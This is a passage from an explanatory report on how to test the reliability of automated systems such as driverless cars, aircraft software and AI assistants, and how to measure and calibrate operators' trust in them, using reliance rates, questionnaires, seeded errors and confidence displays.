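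An operator's experience is much better at exposing a bad system. A system that fails in 10% of uses has a 95% chance of failing at least once in the first 29, so an operator who checks will soon find out.

Pooled records can support a limit for each condition only if they give the mileage driven in that condition. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that the US crash-reporting order doesn't require companies to report how far their driverless cars travel. They work for Waymo, which runs such cars, and to their knowledge only Waymo had published its mileage by area by the end of 2025.

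They also describe a study of driverless cars in San Francisco that shows why the breakdown matters. In early testing, the cars drove in areas where crash rates were below the county average. After the commercial launch, the company used them more in dense areas, and the crash rate expected in the areas where they drove rose to over 30% above the average. The fleet's crash rate could therefore have risen by a third without the cars driving any worse.

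A fleet average can mislead an individual operator for the same reason. The day-and-night system from earlier fails on 1% of tasks by day and 10% at night. If the fleet uses it at night for 2% of tasks, its average failure rate is 1.18%. An operator who works half her shifts at night will see an average of 5.5%. She needs the fleet's rate for each condition, weighted by her own hours.

### Failures too rare to test for

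Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet of autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Scanlon and colleagues give a 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths, which lowers the requirement to 250 million miles.

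A clean record of that length would show only that the cars were at least as safe as the average driver. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20%, and about 96 people would die during that driving. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars were at least as safe as the average driver in that respect.

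The number of miles needed also depends on the required level of confidence. Kalra and Paddock mention that car makers sometimes accept 50% confidence for components. At that level, 64 million miles without a death would be enough, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would pass half the time.

Aviation's limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is much stricter. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft whose system failed at that rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

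Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long testing to a similar standard would take. A one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight means an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. With 10,000 copies of the software running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

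Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can also take too long to be practical. In one experimental program, this method would require removing 23 faults, and the last would take about 340,000 years to show up. The serious faults tend to appear first, so each further improvement takes longer than the one before.

The exception is a system that rarely has to act and is quick to test. If it receives one input a month in service and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing would take only 16 days. An emergency shutdown system comes closer to this than flight controls do. But realistic tests usually take longer than a tenth of a second, and someone has to decide whether each response was right.

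### Combining tests with prior confidence

The zero-failure formula leaves out the grounds developers have for confidence in a system before its first road test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) includes these grounds by using a conservative form of Bayesian inference, which updates a starting probability with new evidence.

In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that a car meets its design goal of being 100 times safer than a human driver. She has no particular view about how safe it is if it misses that goal, so the method makes the least favourable assumption, that it would then be only just worse than a human driver and very hard to tell from an acceptable car. Let p be the human death rate per mile and ε the goal rate. Each death-free mile is slight evidence that the car meets its goal, and n of them multiply the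 odds that it does by about e^((p − ε)n).

She needs odds of 19 to 1 to be 95% confident. She starts at 9 to 1, so the odds must grow by a factor of 19/9, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9 and needs a factor of 171, or 476 million miles. Someone who starts at even odds needs 273 million miles, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure, and someone who is already 95% confident needs none.

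Confidence in the first case therefore depends in large part on prior confidence. Strigini (2025) acknowledges in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on what confidence was possible beforehand.

Starting at 90% is hard to justify. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula, a developer could claim 90% if its last eight systems had all met the same goal. But confirming that they had met a goal this strict would take billions of miles of service for each system. The new system would also have to resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

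The method requires many more miles after a failure. To support a claim that the car is about 2.6 times safer than a human driver, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that it meets its goal needs roughly 190 million death-free miles. If one person dies, Zhao and colleagues put the figure at 3.9 billion. The assessor said only that the car probably meets its goal, so the method assumes the least favourable case consistent with that. After a death, that case is that any car meeting the goal is nearly perfect. A nearly perfect car would almost never kill anyone, so under this assumption a single death is strong evidence that the car doesn't meet the goal.

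### Proofs, monitors and safety cases

A formal proof covers every input at once, which testing can't do. The developers describe the system and its requirement in a mathematical language, then show that the description meets the requirement in every case their assumptions allow. As long as those assumptions hold, an operator can trust that one specified kind of failure won't happen.

Littlewood and Strigini are cautious about proofs because a proof can contain a mistake, in which case it gives no information about how often the system fails, and because it applies to a description of the system, not to the physical product. They thought proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, although in 1993 they knew of no such problem. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, another NASA paper, add that formal verification is manageable only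 if engineers design the system to suit it.

A proof can also be correct and establish the wrong thing. For example, developers might prove that a car always brakes when the distance to a detected obstacle falls to its stopping distance, which they calculate for braking at 1 g. The car can do what they proved and still crash. At 74.7 mph it starts to brake 208 feet away, but on a wet road with half the grip, it needs about 395 feet to stop. If its sensors ignore stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph, as Ford's cruise control does, it never detects a stopped vehicle ahead and doesn't brake at all.

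A runtime monitor is useful when a system is too complex to prove correct. It watches the system during use and switches to a simpler controller if the system is about to do something unsafe. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a subsystem that brings a car to a safe stop. Engineers could build this subsystem without machine learning, which would let them verify it by conventional methods.

A monitor can greatly reduce the testing needed. If the main system fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 100, the pair should fail once in 100,000 hours. Showing that directly would take 300,000 failure-free hours. Testing the parts separately takes 3,000 hours for the main system and about 300 staged failures for the monitor. The overall confidence is then slightly lower, but still at least 90%.

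This calculation assumes that the monitor fails independently of the main system. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several programs together improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every program. If a tenth of the main system's failures happen in fog that also blinds the monitor, the pair will fail about once in 9,200 hours. The safe stop may also be unsafe, since both BlueCruise drivers hit cars that had stopped in a traffic lane.

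A safety case brings the evidence together in a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), for example, includes the conservative Bayesian method to reduce road testing to a feasible amount. The main benefit for operators is that a good safety case states its assumptions, so whoever writes the operators' instructions can see which assumptions depend on the operators. Boeing made such an assumption when it expected pilots to recognise an MCAS fault quickly.

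Even a well-supported argument can leave considerable doubt. If it depends on five independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five hold is 77%. A safety case also can't account for a hazard that nobody thought of.

### After an update or a change of conditions

Strictly speaking, a test record applies only to the software version tested. Fixing a fault usually makes software more reliable, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can introduce a new fault that makes the system worse by any amount. To be confident that a fix has done no harm, testers have to run the repaired system for a long time.

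Adding the old version's operating hours to the new version's can hide a drop in reliability. If the old version ran for 30,000 hours without failing and the new one fails in its first 1,000, the combined record is one failure in 31,000 hours. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) explains that a longer history with the old system makes the estimate slower to reach the new failure rate. It recommends asking experts how much the change is likely to have affected reliability, and using their answer as the starting point for the new estimate.

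Zhao and colleagues calculate how much road testing a new version of a self-driving car needs, given how sure an assessor is that it is no worse than the old one. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough in their earlier example to show that it is at least as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain, the new version needs no further testing. If she is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million death-free miles, and if she is 80% sure, about 170 million.

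The last figure is more than the old version originally needed. The assessor began with 90% confidence that the old version met its design goal, but she has only 80% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. The method assumes that if the new version is worse, it is just bad enough to be unacceptable. The same figures apply when the software stays the same but the car moves to a new city.

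Developers can sometimes reduce the uncertainty about a new version with less work by running it and the old version on the same recorded inputs, which doesn't require knowing the correct outputs. If 3,000 inputs sampled from real use produce identical outputs, the versions probably differ in less than 0.1% of cases, so the new version's failure rate is probably no more than 0.1 percentage points higher than the old one's. This works poorly for a language model, whose wording can change every time it runs, and for a system whose actions affect its later inputs.

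A proof still applies after an update if the part it covers and its assumptions haven't changed. So if engineers verified a monitor separately, its proof can still hold after they replace the learned system it watches. The monitor's success rate may not carry over, because the new system may fail in ways the monitor has never had to detect.

A system that changes after testing may need to be tested again. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, the report of a 2021 workshop at a University of Maryland defence laboratory, recommends testing systems that keep learning throughout their service, in conditions that match their use and with the people who will operate them. For language models, Zhao wants every reliability claim to specify the version, users and conditions it covers. An operator who has received 300 good answers from an AI agent could then at least tell whether she is still using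 the version that gave them.

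## How to measure whether operators trust a system appropriately

Test evidence supports different levels of trust in different operating conditions, so an assessor has to measure operators' trust separately in each of those conditions.

### Steps in the measurement

The assessor first chooses at least two conditions in which the system's reliability is known and clearly different. If the system were equally reliable in all of them, an operator who ignored the conditions would look as well calibrated as one who paid attention to them. She can measure the reliability in tests or set it in a simulator. She then has operators work in each condition, asks how much they trust the system there, and records which outputs they accept, reject and check. Finally, she compares their ratings and behaviour with the system's reliability in each condition.

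Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, describe a planned study of this kind. Players will sort shapes on a conveyor belt and can hand any share of the work to a robot called Otto. That share measures their reliance. Otto will sort 20%, 50% or 80% of its shapes in time, depending on the round. After every 20 shapes, the game will stop and players will report how much they trust Otto and how much they trust themselves. The second answer matters because a player who gives Otto little to do may doubt Otto, or may just think she is faster.

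Operators need time to learn what a system can do before anyone measures their trust. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) reports an online experiment in which people's choices about when to use an automated aid settled after about 15 trials on average, although 12% of participants never settled. The aid was right either 90% or 60% of the time, so participants soon saw it fail. With a system that is right 99% of the time, an operator has only a 14% chance of seeing a failure in 15 outputs, and would need far longer to notice that the system does worse in some conditions.

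### What the questionnaires ask

*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), a guide for defence testers, counts more than 60 proposed trust measures, which vary widely in reliability and validity. The best known comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998; journal version 2000). Operators rate 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", from 1 to 7.

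Jian and colleagues built the scale from a list of words related to trust, which seven graduate students of English or linguistics helped to assemble. Then 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, and 30 more judged how similar pairs of the words were. The researchers grouped the words by similarity and wrote a statement for each group. Nobody in the three studies used an automated system, which may explain why some statements suit a dishonest colleague better than a machine. For example, an operator who thinks her radar misses small aircraft has no reason to call it deceptive.

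Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because the words most related to trust were the least related to distrust (a correlation of −0.95 for automated systems). Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this by having 1,485 people watch and rate trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems. Trust and distrust came out as separate factors rather than a single scale. The two findings are compatible because a person can feel some of both, even though the words have opposite meanings. For example, a driver can trust her navigation system's routes but distrust what it does with her location. An assessor who uses this questionnaire should therefore report the two scores separately.

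*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the original version of the survey is skewed towards positive ratings. An assessor who looks only at the level of the scores could mistake that skew for overtrust. The skew does less harm when she compares scores between conditions, as long as it is similar in each.

Researchers at the US Institute for Defense Analyses developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which avoids language about motives. Four of its nine statements concern the operator's understanding of the system, such as "I understand the system's limitations". The other five concern the system's performance, such as "The system performs consistently" and "I am rarely surprised by how the system responds". Scoring the two parts separately can identify operators who rate a system's performance highly but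 report that they don't understand it.

TOAST can't identify operators who wrongly believe they understand a system. The San Antonio driver might have agreed that he understood BlueCruise's limitations without knowing that the car, at 75 mph, was unlikely to brake for a stationary vehicle. To find this out, an assessor has to ask factual questions, such as what the car will do in that situation. Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024) point out in *Trust Us* that questions about understanding also don't measure trust directly, although understanding a system may influence trust in it. An operator who understands a bad system perfectly should score high on one part of TOAST and low on the other, so the total of the two scores has little meaning.

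Porter and Fealing used TOAST in an experiment where 294 people sorted bullets from empty casings with help from an automated aid. After the first round, TOAST scores fell among people whose aid was 60% accurate and stayed about the same among those whose aid was 90% accurate. In the second round, participants chose whether to use the aid for blocks of four items, with penalties of 1 to 100 points for each mistake. More of them sorted by hand when the penalty was high, but how strongly a person reacted to the penalties did not correlate with her TOAST score (r = −0.03). This is weaker evidence against TOAST than it seems, because a person's reaction to the penalties reflects her sensitivity to the stakes, and people who use the aid at very different rates can react to higher penalties in the same way.

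A broader questionnaire by Körber, with 19 statements, is reproduced in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025). It also asks whether the developers are trustworthy and whether the operator already knows similar systems. An operator's answers to those questions shouldn't change at nightfall, so an assessor can learn little from them about whether her trust follows the conditions. A questionnaire about the current situation is better for that purpose. *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)* presents one for drivers. Its scores differed between people who had watched a video of a near-failure and people who had watched uneventful driving.

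These scores cannot be compared directly with a reliability figure, because an operator who rates a system 6 out of 7 does not mean that she expects it to be right six times in seven. The assessor should also ask her, "Out of 1,000 outputs at night, how many do you expect to be wrong?" Her answer is a belief about reliability, which is only one part of trust, but it can be compared with the test results because it is in the same units.

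### The two reliance rates

Two rates describe how well an operator's reliance fits the system's performance:

- the share of wrong outputs that she accepts, which measures overreliance
- the share of correct outputs that she rejects, which measures underreliance.

It is a common mistake to use her overall acceptance rate instead. Suppose a system makes 200 recommendations, and she responds as follows.

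| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Wrong recommendations | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| All | 185 | 15 | 200 |

An operator's acceptance rate can be close to a system's accuracy even when she accepts most of its errors. Suppose a system makes 200 recommendations, of which 180 (90%) are correct, and an operator accepts 185 (92.5%). She rejects 9 of the correct recommendations (5%) and accepts 14 of the 20 wrong ones (70%). A second operator could reach the same acceptance rate by accepting all 180 correct recommendations and only 5 wrong ones (25%), and a third by accepting 165 correct recommendations and all 20 wrong ones.

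The two rates also help to predict what would happen if she became more suspicious. Signal detection theory assumes that she forms an uncertain impression of each recommendation and compares it with a cut-off. In the theory's simplest form, if she moved the cut-off far enough to accept only 6 of the wrong recommendations, without getting better at telling right from wrong, she would reject about 50 correct ones instead of 9. That is about five extra needless rejections for each extra error caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Helping her to recognise errors could reduce both rates, which lower trust alone cannot do.

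Twenty errors are too few for a precise estimate. She accepted 14 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 88% for the share of errors she accepts. The rate for correct recommendations is much more certain, at about 2% to 9%, because there were 180 of them.

An operator who accepts an output hasn't necessarily relied on it, since she might have reached the same answer alone. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues addressed this by having 184 people answer each of 20 logic puzzles before seeing advice from a simulated AI, which was wrong on half the puzzles. The researchers could then count how often wrong advice made someone abandon a right answer. But people who must answer first do work that an operator with a trusted aid might skip, so this method could miss the complacency an assessor is looking for.

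The same study shows that the rates depend strongly on how the AI presents its advice. Among people whose first answer was wrong, Fregosi and colleagues compared the odds of staying wrong despite correct advice with the odds of switching to the right answer. The ratio was 0.53 when the AI expressed high confidence and 5.96 when it expressed low confidence. An assessor should therefore measure the rates with the display that operators will use.

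Both rates depend on someone knowing which outputs are wrong. Williams's study of New York's court rules on AI, *From Process to Evidence* (2026), explains why this is hard in legal drafting. A reviewer can look up a suspicious citation, but if the AI left out an important precedent, nothing in the text points to it, and she would have to redo the research to find it. An assessor who counts only the errors visible in the drafts will overestimate the system's reliability and underestimate the share of errors that lawyers accept.

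### What the calibration error hides

An assessor can summarise the match between stated trust and reliability as a calibration error. If T is the percentage of outputs an operator expects to be right in a condition, R is the percentage that are right, and there are k conditions, then:

calibration error = (|T₁ − R₁| + … + |Tₖ − Rₖ|) / k

A value of zero means that the operator's expectations match the system's performance in every condition. Very different operators can share any other value. The three operators in this table all work with the system that is right 99% of the time by day and 90% at night.

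| Operator | Expects by day | Expects at night | Calibration error | Average gap with its sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94.5% | 94.5% | 4.5 points | 0 |
| B | 94.5% | 85.5% | 4.5 points | −4.5 points |
| C | 100% | 98% | 4.5 points | +4.5 points |

Operator A doesn't realize that conditions affect the system's reliability. Operator B knows exactly how much worse the system gets at night but trusts it slightly too little in every condition. Operator C is the most dangerous, because at night she expects 2 failures in 100 outputs and 10 occur. Keeping the sign of each gap, which shows whether the operator trusts the system too much or too little, distinguishes the three. But averaging the signed gaps gives A a perfect score, because her distrust by day cancels her overtrust at night. Reporting every condition separately is safest.

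Percentage points also make misjudgments of very reliable systems look trivial. An operator who expects 99.99% reliability from a system that is right 99% of the time is off by less than one point, but in 10,000 cases she expects one failure and there are about 100. For such systems, comparing the expected number of failures with the actual number is better.

An operator can have a calibration error of zero and still miss every mistake. Someone who correctly expects 10 wrong outputs in 100 may not know which 10 are wrong, and may accept them all.

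Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to track calibration during use with a single number. They built a chatbot that continually estimates the user's trust and its own trustworthiness, and intervenes when the difference between them is too large. The trust estimate combines the user's ratings with how often she accepts the chatbot's answers, and acceptance gets about 85% of the weight. A user who says she distrusts the chatbot but accepts every answer will therefore appear to trust it. The trustworthiness estimate is also flawed because it starts from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the task. After 15 sessions, Ding and colleagues concluded that the decision to intervene should be based on the underlying evidence, not on the difference between two summary figures.

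### When real failures are too rare

The more reliable a system is, the longer it takes to learn how its operators respond to its failures. To estimate within 10 percentage points how often operators accept wrong outputs, an assessor needs to observe up to 96 wrong outputs. If the system is wrong once in 10 outputs, that takes 960 outputs. If it is wrong once in 1,000, it takes 96,000, or more than two and a half years of work for someone who handles 100 a day.

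The usual remedy is for the assessor to insert wrong outputs, called seeded errors, and count how many the operators catch. But seeded errors change what operators expect. Suppose an operator handles 2,000 outputs from a system that is wrong once in 1,000, and the assessor adds 20 seeded errors. The operator now meets 22 errors instead of 2. She has good reason to become more careful, so she will probably catch a larger share of errors than she would in ordinary work.

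Fregosi and colleagues avoided wrong advice in their first three puzzles so that participants would not distrust the AI too much. The 10 wrong answers therefore all came in the last 17 puzzles, and people who see errors that often may behave differently from an operator who sees one a month. Seeded failures can also distort questionnaire results, because visible errors lower trust. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites evidence that this effect is weaker among people who already know the system's limitations. An assessor should therefore collect trust ratings both before and after the first seeded failure.

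One way to limit the distortion is to give many operators one seeded failure each, so that none of them sees more than one extra error. If 70 out of 100 operators accept the failure, the 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate is about 60% to 79%. This rate describes the group and doesn't show which operators need help. The method also works only until the first operators tell their colleagues about the seeded failures.

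A seeded failure is useful only if it resembles a real one. Boeing's simulations of an MCAS fault were unrealistic because they left out the alarms. Failures that testers invent may also be easier to spot than ones nobody thought of. An assessor can plant a false citation in a draft and remove it before anyone files the document, but she can't safely make a car ignore a stopped vehicle on a motorway. She has to use a simulator or a test track, where drivers know they are unlikely to get hurt.

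An assessor can also measure separately how often operators check outputs and how well they check them. Measuring how often they check doesn't require any failures, because the assessor can record where drivers look or whether lawyers open the cases an AI cites. To measure how well they check, the assessor can run a separate exercise in which operators know that some outputs are wrong and look for them. If an operator checks 60% of outputs in ordinary work and finds half the errors in the outputs she checks, she catches 30% of errors and misses 70%. This assumes that she is equally likely to check wrong and correct outputs. She will probably check more thoroughly in the exercise than at work, in which case the true share of missed errors is higher.

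### Whether to measure trust at all

Some researchers doubt that assessors should measure trust at all, partly because they disagree about what it is. Wisniewski and colleagues compare the two definitions that AI researchers cite most. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, while Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define it as an intention, a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. A driver may say she trusts her navigation system to find the best route but then stay on her usual road. She trusts it by the first definition but not by the second.

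Wisniewski and colleagues reconcile the definitions by proposing that people weigh their attitude towards a system against the perceived risk of doing without it. A driver can therefore judge her navigation system's reliability correctly, with a calibration error of zero, and still follow it when she shouldn't because she underestimates her own ability to find the way. This is a good argument for supplementing ratings with questions about self-confidence and perceived risk. Attitude still matters on this account, since it is one of the two things people weigh.

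*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, an October 2026 paper, makes a more radical objection, arguing that researchers have applied trust calibration to problems it doesn't suit. Calibration requires a correct answer to compare the system's output with, and goals that stay fixed. In the paper's example, a hiker asks an AI which path to take as a storm approaches. The AI correctly says that the left path is shorter. He takes it, finds no shelter, slips on wet ground and injures his head. His trust in the AI's answer was justified, but the important question was whether to take the shortest path, wait or turn back. An AI can also change what its user wants, which changes the standard for judging its advice.

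The argument is strongest for open-ended advice, such as how to run a lawsuit or plan a career. The paper accepts that calibration is useful for well-defined problems and that trust has some relevance. Whether an aircraft is a missile and whether a car will stop for an obstacle are well-defined problems. The argument also applies to the two reliance rates, because counting wrong outputs requires knowing which outputs are wrong. It therefore gives no reason to prefer measuring reliance to measuring trust.

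Williams gives a better reason to measure what operators do rather than how much they say they trust a system. New York's court rules require lawyers to verify AI-assisted filings regardless of how they feel about the AI, since "law regulates conduct, not attitudes". Harm also comes from what operators do. Ratings can even lead to the wrong correction. Skitka's students relied too much on an aid they underrated, so a survey of their beliefs would have suggested that they needed to trust it more.

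Advocates of measuring trust can reply that attitudes may give a warning before behaviour fails. While a system is working, an operator who would catch a failure and one who wouldn't may both accept every output. Asking what each expects could reveal the difference before an accident. Razin and Alexander argue that failing to measure trust can have serious consequences, and their main example is the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. They recommend combining surveys with measures of behaviour.

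That example suggests that trust mattered, but nobody had measured the crews' trust beforehand, so it can't show that a survey would have given a warning. The closest support comes from the simulated process-control work that Lee and See review, in which changes in trust helped to predict later changes in reliance. Those operators could see the faults, whereas an early warning is most valuable before any fault has appeared. A proper test would record operators' expectations and how often they check, introduce one failure months later, and see whether the expectations improve the prediction of who misses it. Until someone runs such a test, a good trust score doesn't justify skipping the behavioural tests.

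Ratings are better used to explain a bad result. If two operators each accept 70% of a system's errors, one may overestimate its reliability, while the other knows the true error rate but can't recognise the errors or has no time to look for them. Asking both how often they expect the system to be wrong can show which operator has which problem.

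## How to show operators what a system can and cannot do

If operators expect 2 failures in 100 outputs at night and the system produces 10, the obvious remedy is to tell them the actual rate. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed experiments on such remedies. From more than 1,000 papers, they kept 96 that compared people's trust with what the system could do, and left out those that only tried to raise trust.

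In most experiments, people could usually tell a reliable system from an unreliable one without help, although in some they trusted the unreliable system too much and the reliable one too little. Results on what helps are much less consistent. Explanations, feedback and displays of uncertainty each worked in some experiments and had no effect in others.

Part of the disagreement may come from how experimenters measured trust. Most often, they checked only whether people trusted a more reliable system more than a less reliable one, which people can do while overtrusting both. Wischnewski and colleagues also found no field studies, and only eight of the 61 laboratory studies explicitly recruited experts. Their search ended in November 2022, before most of the research on AI agents.

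### Figures and reasons given in advance

The simplest way to pass on test results is to give operators a figure before they start. In a driving experiment by Khastgir and colleagues that the review describes, people learned in advance what an automated vehicle could and could not do. This increased their trust in both a more capable and a less capable vehicle, and they had fewer accidents in the less capable one. Since trust rose even in the less capable vehicle, the accident count is better evidence than trust that the information helped.

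A wrong reliability figure may do little harm if people can quickly see that it is wrong. When Rechkemmer and a colleague gave people false figures, they soon disregarded the figures and relied on what they observed. But this depends on failures being common, so errors in a manual last longest for the most reliable systems. Someone who is told that a system is right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 70%, will see about 6 errors in the first 20 outputs instead of 2. Someone who is told 99.9%, when the true figure is 99%, has an 82% chance of seeing no errors in the first 20.

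Operators also want to know why a system fails. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students used advice from an automated aid to decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when they were unwarranted.

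Giving operators a reason for a system's failures can therefore lead them to excuse those failures. The reason is more useful if it names a condition the operator can see and gives the failure rate under that condition. The manual for the day-and-night system could state that its camera needs light and give separate failure rates for day and night. An operator who reads this knows when to be careful as well as why the system fails.

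Developers of AI systems often have more to report than failure rates. The Trust Calibration Maturity Model, which Steinmetz and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives developers a format for summarising how thoroughly they have studied a system, under five headings: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. Steinmetz and colleagues demonstrated it on ChatGPT, for questions in nuclear science, and on a set of models that classify seismic events.

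The ratings describe the quality of the analysis, so a thoroughly studied system can rate highly and still fail often. An operator who saw only the ratings could easily mistake them for reliability ratings. They are probably more useful to whoever writes the operator's instructions, because a low robustness rating is a sign that the failure rates may not hold in new conditions.

### Confidence shown case by case

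An overall failure rate doesn't help an operator decide whether a particular piece of advice is wrong. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that might help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, using an automated aid to detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite responses, so following wrong advice can make things worse.

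Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. Pilots in the second group had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

According to the review by Wischnewski and colleagues, the researchers told the pilots that the aid used a neural network, but this was a cover story. The researchers could therefore presumably control how well the aid's confidence matched its accuracy. A real network's confidence may be wrong, and the review cites an experiment in which unreliable uncertainty cues led people to trust a system too much.

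Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 48 are wrong, and labels 200 of the outputs "low confidence". If the operator checks only those 200 and finds every error among them, the number of errors she catches depends on how many of the 48 wrong outputs were labeled "low confidence".

| Quality of the labels | Errors labelled low confidence | Errors labelled high confidence | Share caught |
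|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 40 | 8 | 83% |
| Poor | 24 | 24 | 50% |
| No better than chance | About 10 | About 38 | 20% |

Without labels, the operator catches about 24 errors by checking half of all outputs at random. Good labels let her catch 40 with less than half the work. If the labels are worthless, she catches only about 10, though she may feel better informed than before.

A system's confidence can match its accuracy on average without helping the operator decide which outputs to check. If the system in the example, which is right 95.2% of the time, displayed "95.2%" beside every output, the figure would be correct but would not distinguish likely errors from the rest. Developers should therefore report, for each set of operating conditions, what share of the errors came with high confidence.

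Inputs unlike a model's training examples are a particular problem because the model can still be confident about them. The skin-cancer system in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* therefore displays two scores. One gives the model's estimate that a mole is a melanoma, and the other shows how consistent the image is with the training examples. In one case the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the consistency score was only 11, which suggests that the 98 deserves little weight.

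Confidence displays also take effort to read, and they increased workload in some, but not all, of the experiments in the review. In one experiment, showing the probability of each possible answer didn't help people judge whether to trust the system.

### Transparency and feedback on misplaced trust

A display can also show more of the information behind the advice. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (University of Western Australia, 2025) reports an experiment in which people managed missions for uninhabited vehicles by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. Each participant used both a less transparent and a more transparent display. With the more transparent one, they were better at accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. They also decided faster and reported less workload.

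When their trust was inappropriate, some participants also received feedback to take their time and check the display carefully. This feedback did not make their decisions more accurate with either display.

The 2023 review describes an experiment on detecting potholes in which Okamura and Yamada had more success with a similar idea. Their cues appeared when someone ignored the system while it was accurate, or relied on it while it was inaccurate. People who received these cues did better than people who saw the system's performance all the time. Their cues may have worked better than a reminder to be careful because they pointed to a specific mismatch between trust and accuracy, whereas a reminder adds no information about the system. The tasks also differed, so this is only a guess.

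Both kinds of feedback depend on knowing how accurate the system is at that moment. An experimenter knows because she controls the accuracy. In ordinary use, a car that fails to detect a stopped vehicle has no signal that it has failed, so it can't warn the driver that she is relying on it too much.

Feedback is more practical when the limit depends on something the system can measure. Ford's cruise control, for example, ignores stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above a certain speed. The car always measures its own speed, so a display could alert the driver whenever she exceeds that speed.

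### Disclosing limits to lay users

Professional operators usually get some training, but someone who downloads a medical app may see only an introductory screen. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested what such an introduction can achieve by having 418 people in the UK each rate 15 predictions from a skin-cancer system.

Everyone learned the system's overall accuracy. One group saw no example predictions, a second saw confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a great deal.

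Compared with showing no examples, disclosing the limitation had a small effect on how people rated individual predictions and no reliable effect on their general trust in the system. Whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions made almost no difference.

The set of 15 cases each person happened to see seemed to matter far more than the introductions. On average, it explained about 31% of the variation in how closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the system's performance, while the introductions explained only about another 3%. The researchers conclude that hands-on experience had the most influence.

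The 31% is probably inflated by how the match was measured, which was usually as the difference between a person's rating and the system's performance on the cases that person saw. Suppose everyone gives a rating of 70%, and the system is right in 60% of one set and 90% of another. The differences are then 10 and 20 points, so the set of cases explains all of the variation even though nobody has learned from experience. For the ratings themselves, the gap was much smaller, with the sets explaining 6.4% of the variation and the introductions another 5.4%. The match also did not clearly improve over the 15 cases.

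The disclosed limitation may also have been hard to use, because knowing that a blur can change a prediction doesn't help a person work out which of 15 predictions is wrong. If the system often failed on dark photographs, telling people so would give them something to look for. The experiment measured only what people said about the predictions, so it can't show whether disclosure would change what they did.

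### Explanations

An explanation gives reasons for a particular output, for example by highlighting the parts of a photograph that influenced it most. It is meant to help operators notice when those reasons are bad, but a good-looking explanation can make wrong advice more convincing.

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked people either to judge whether reviews were positive or to answer law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

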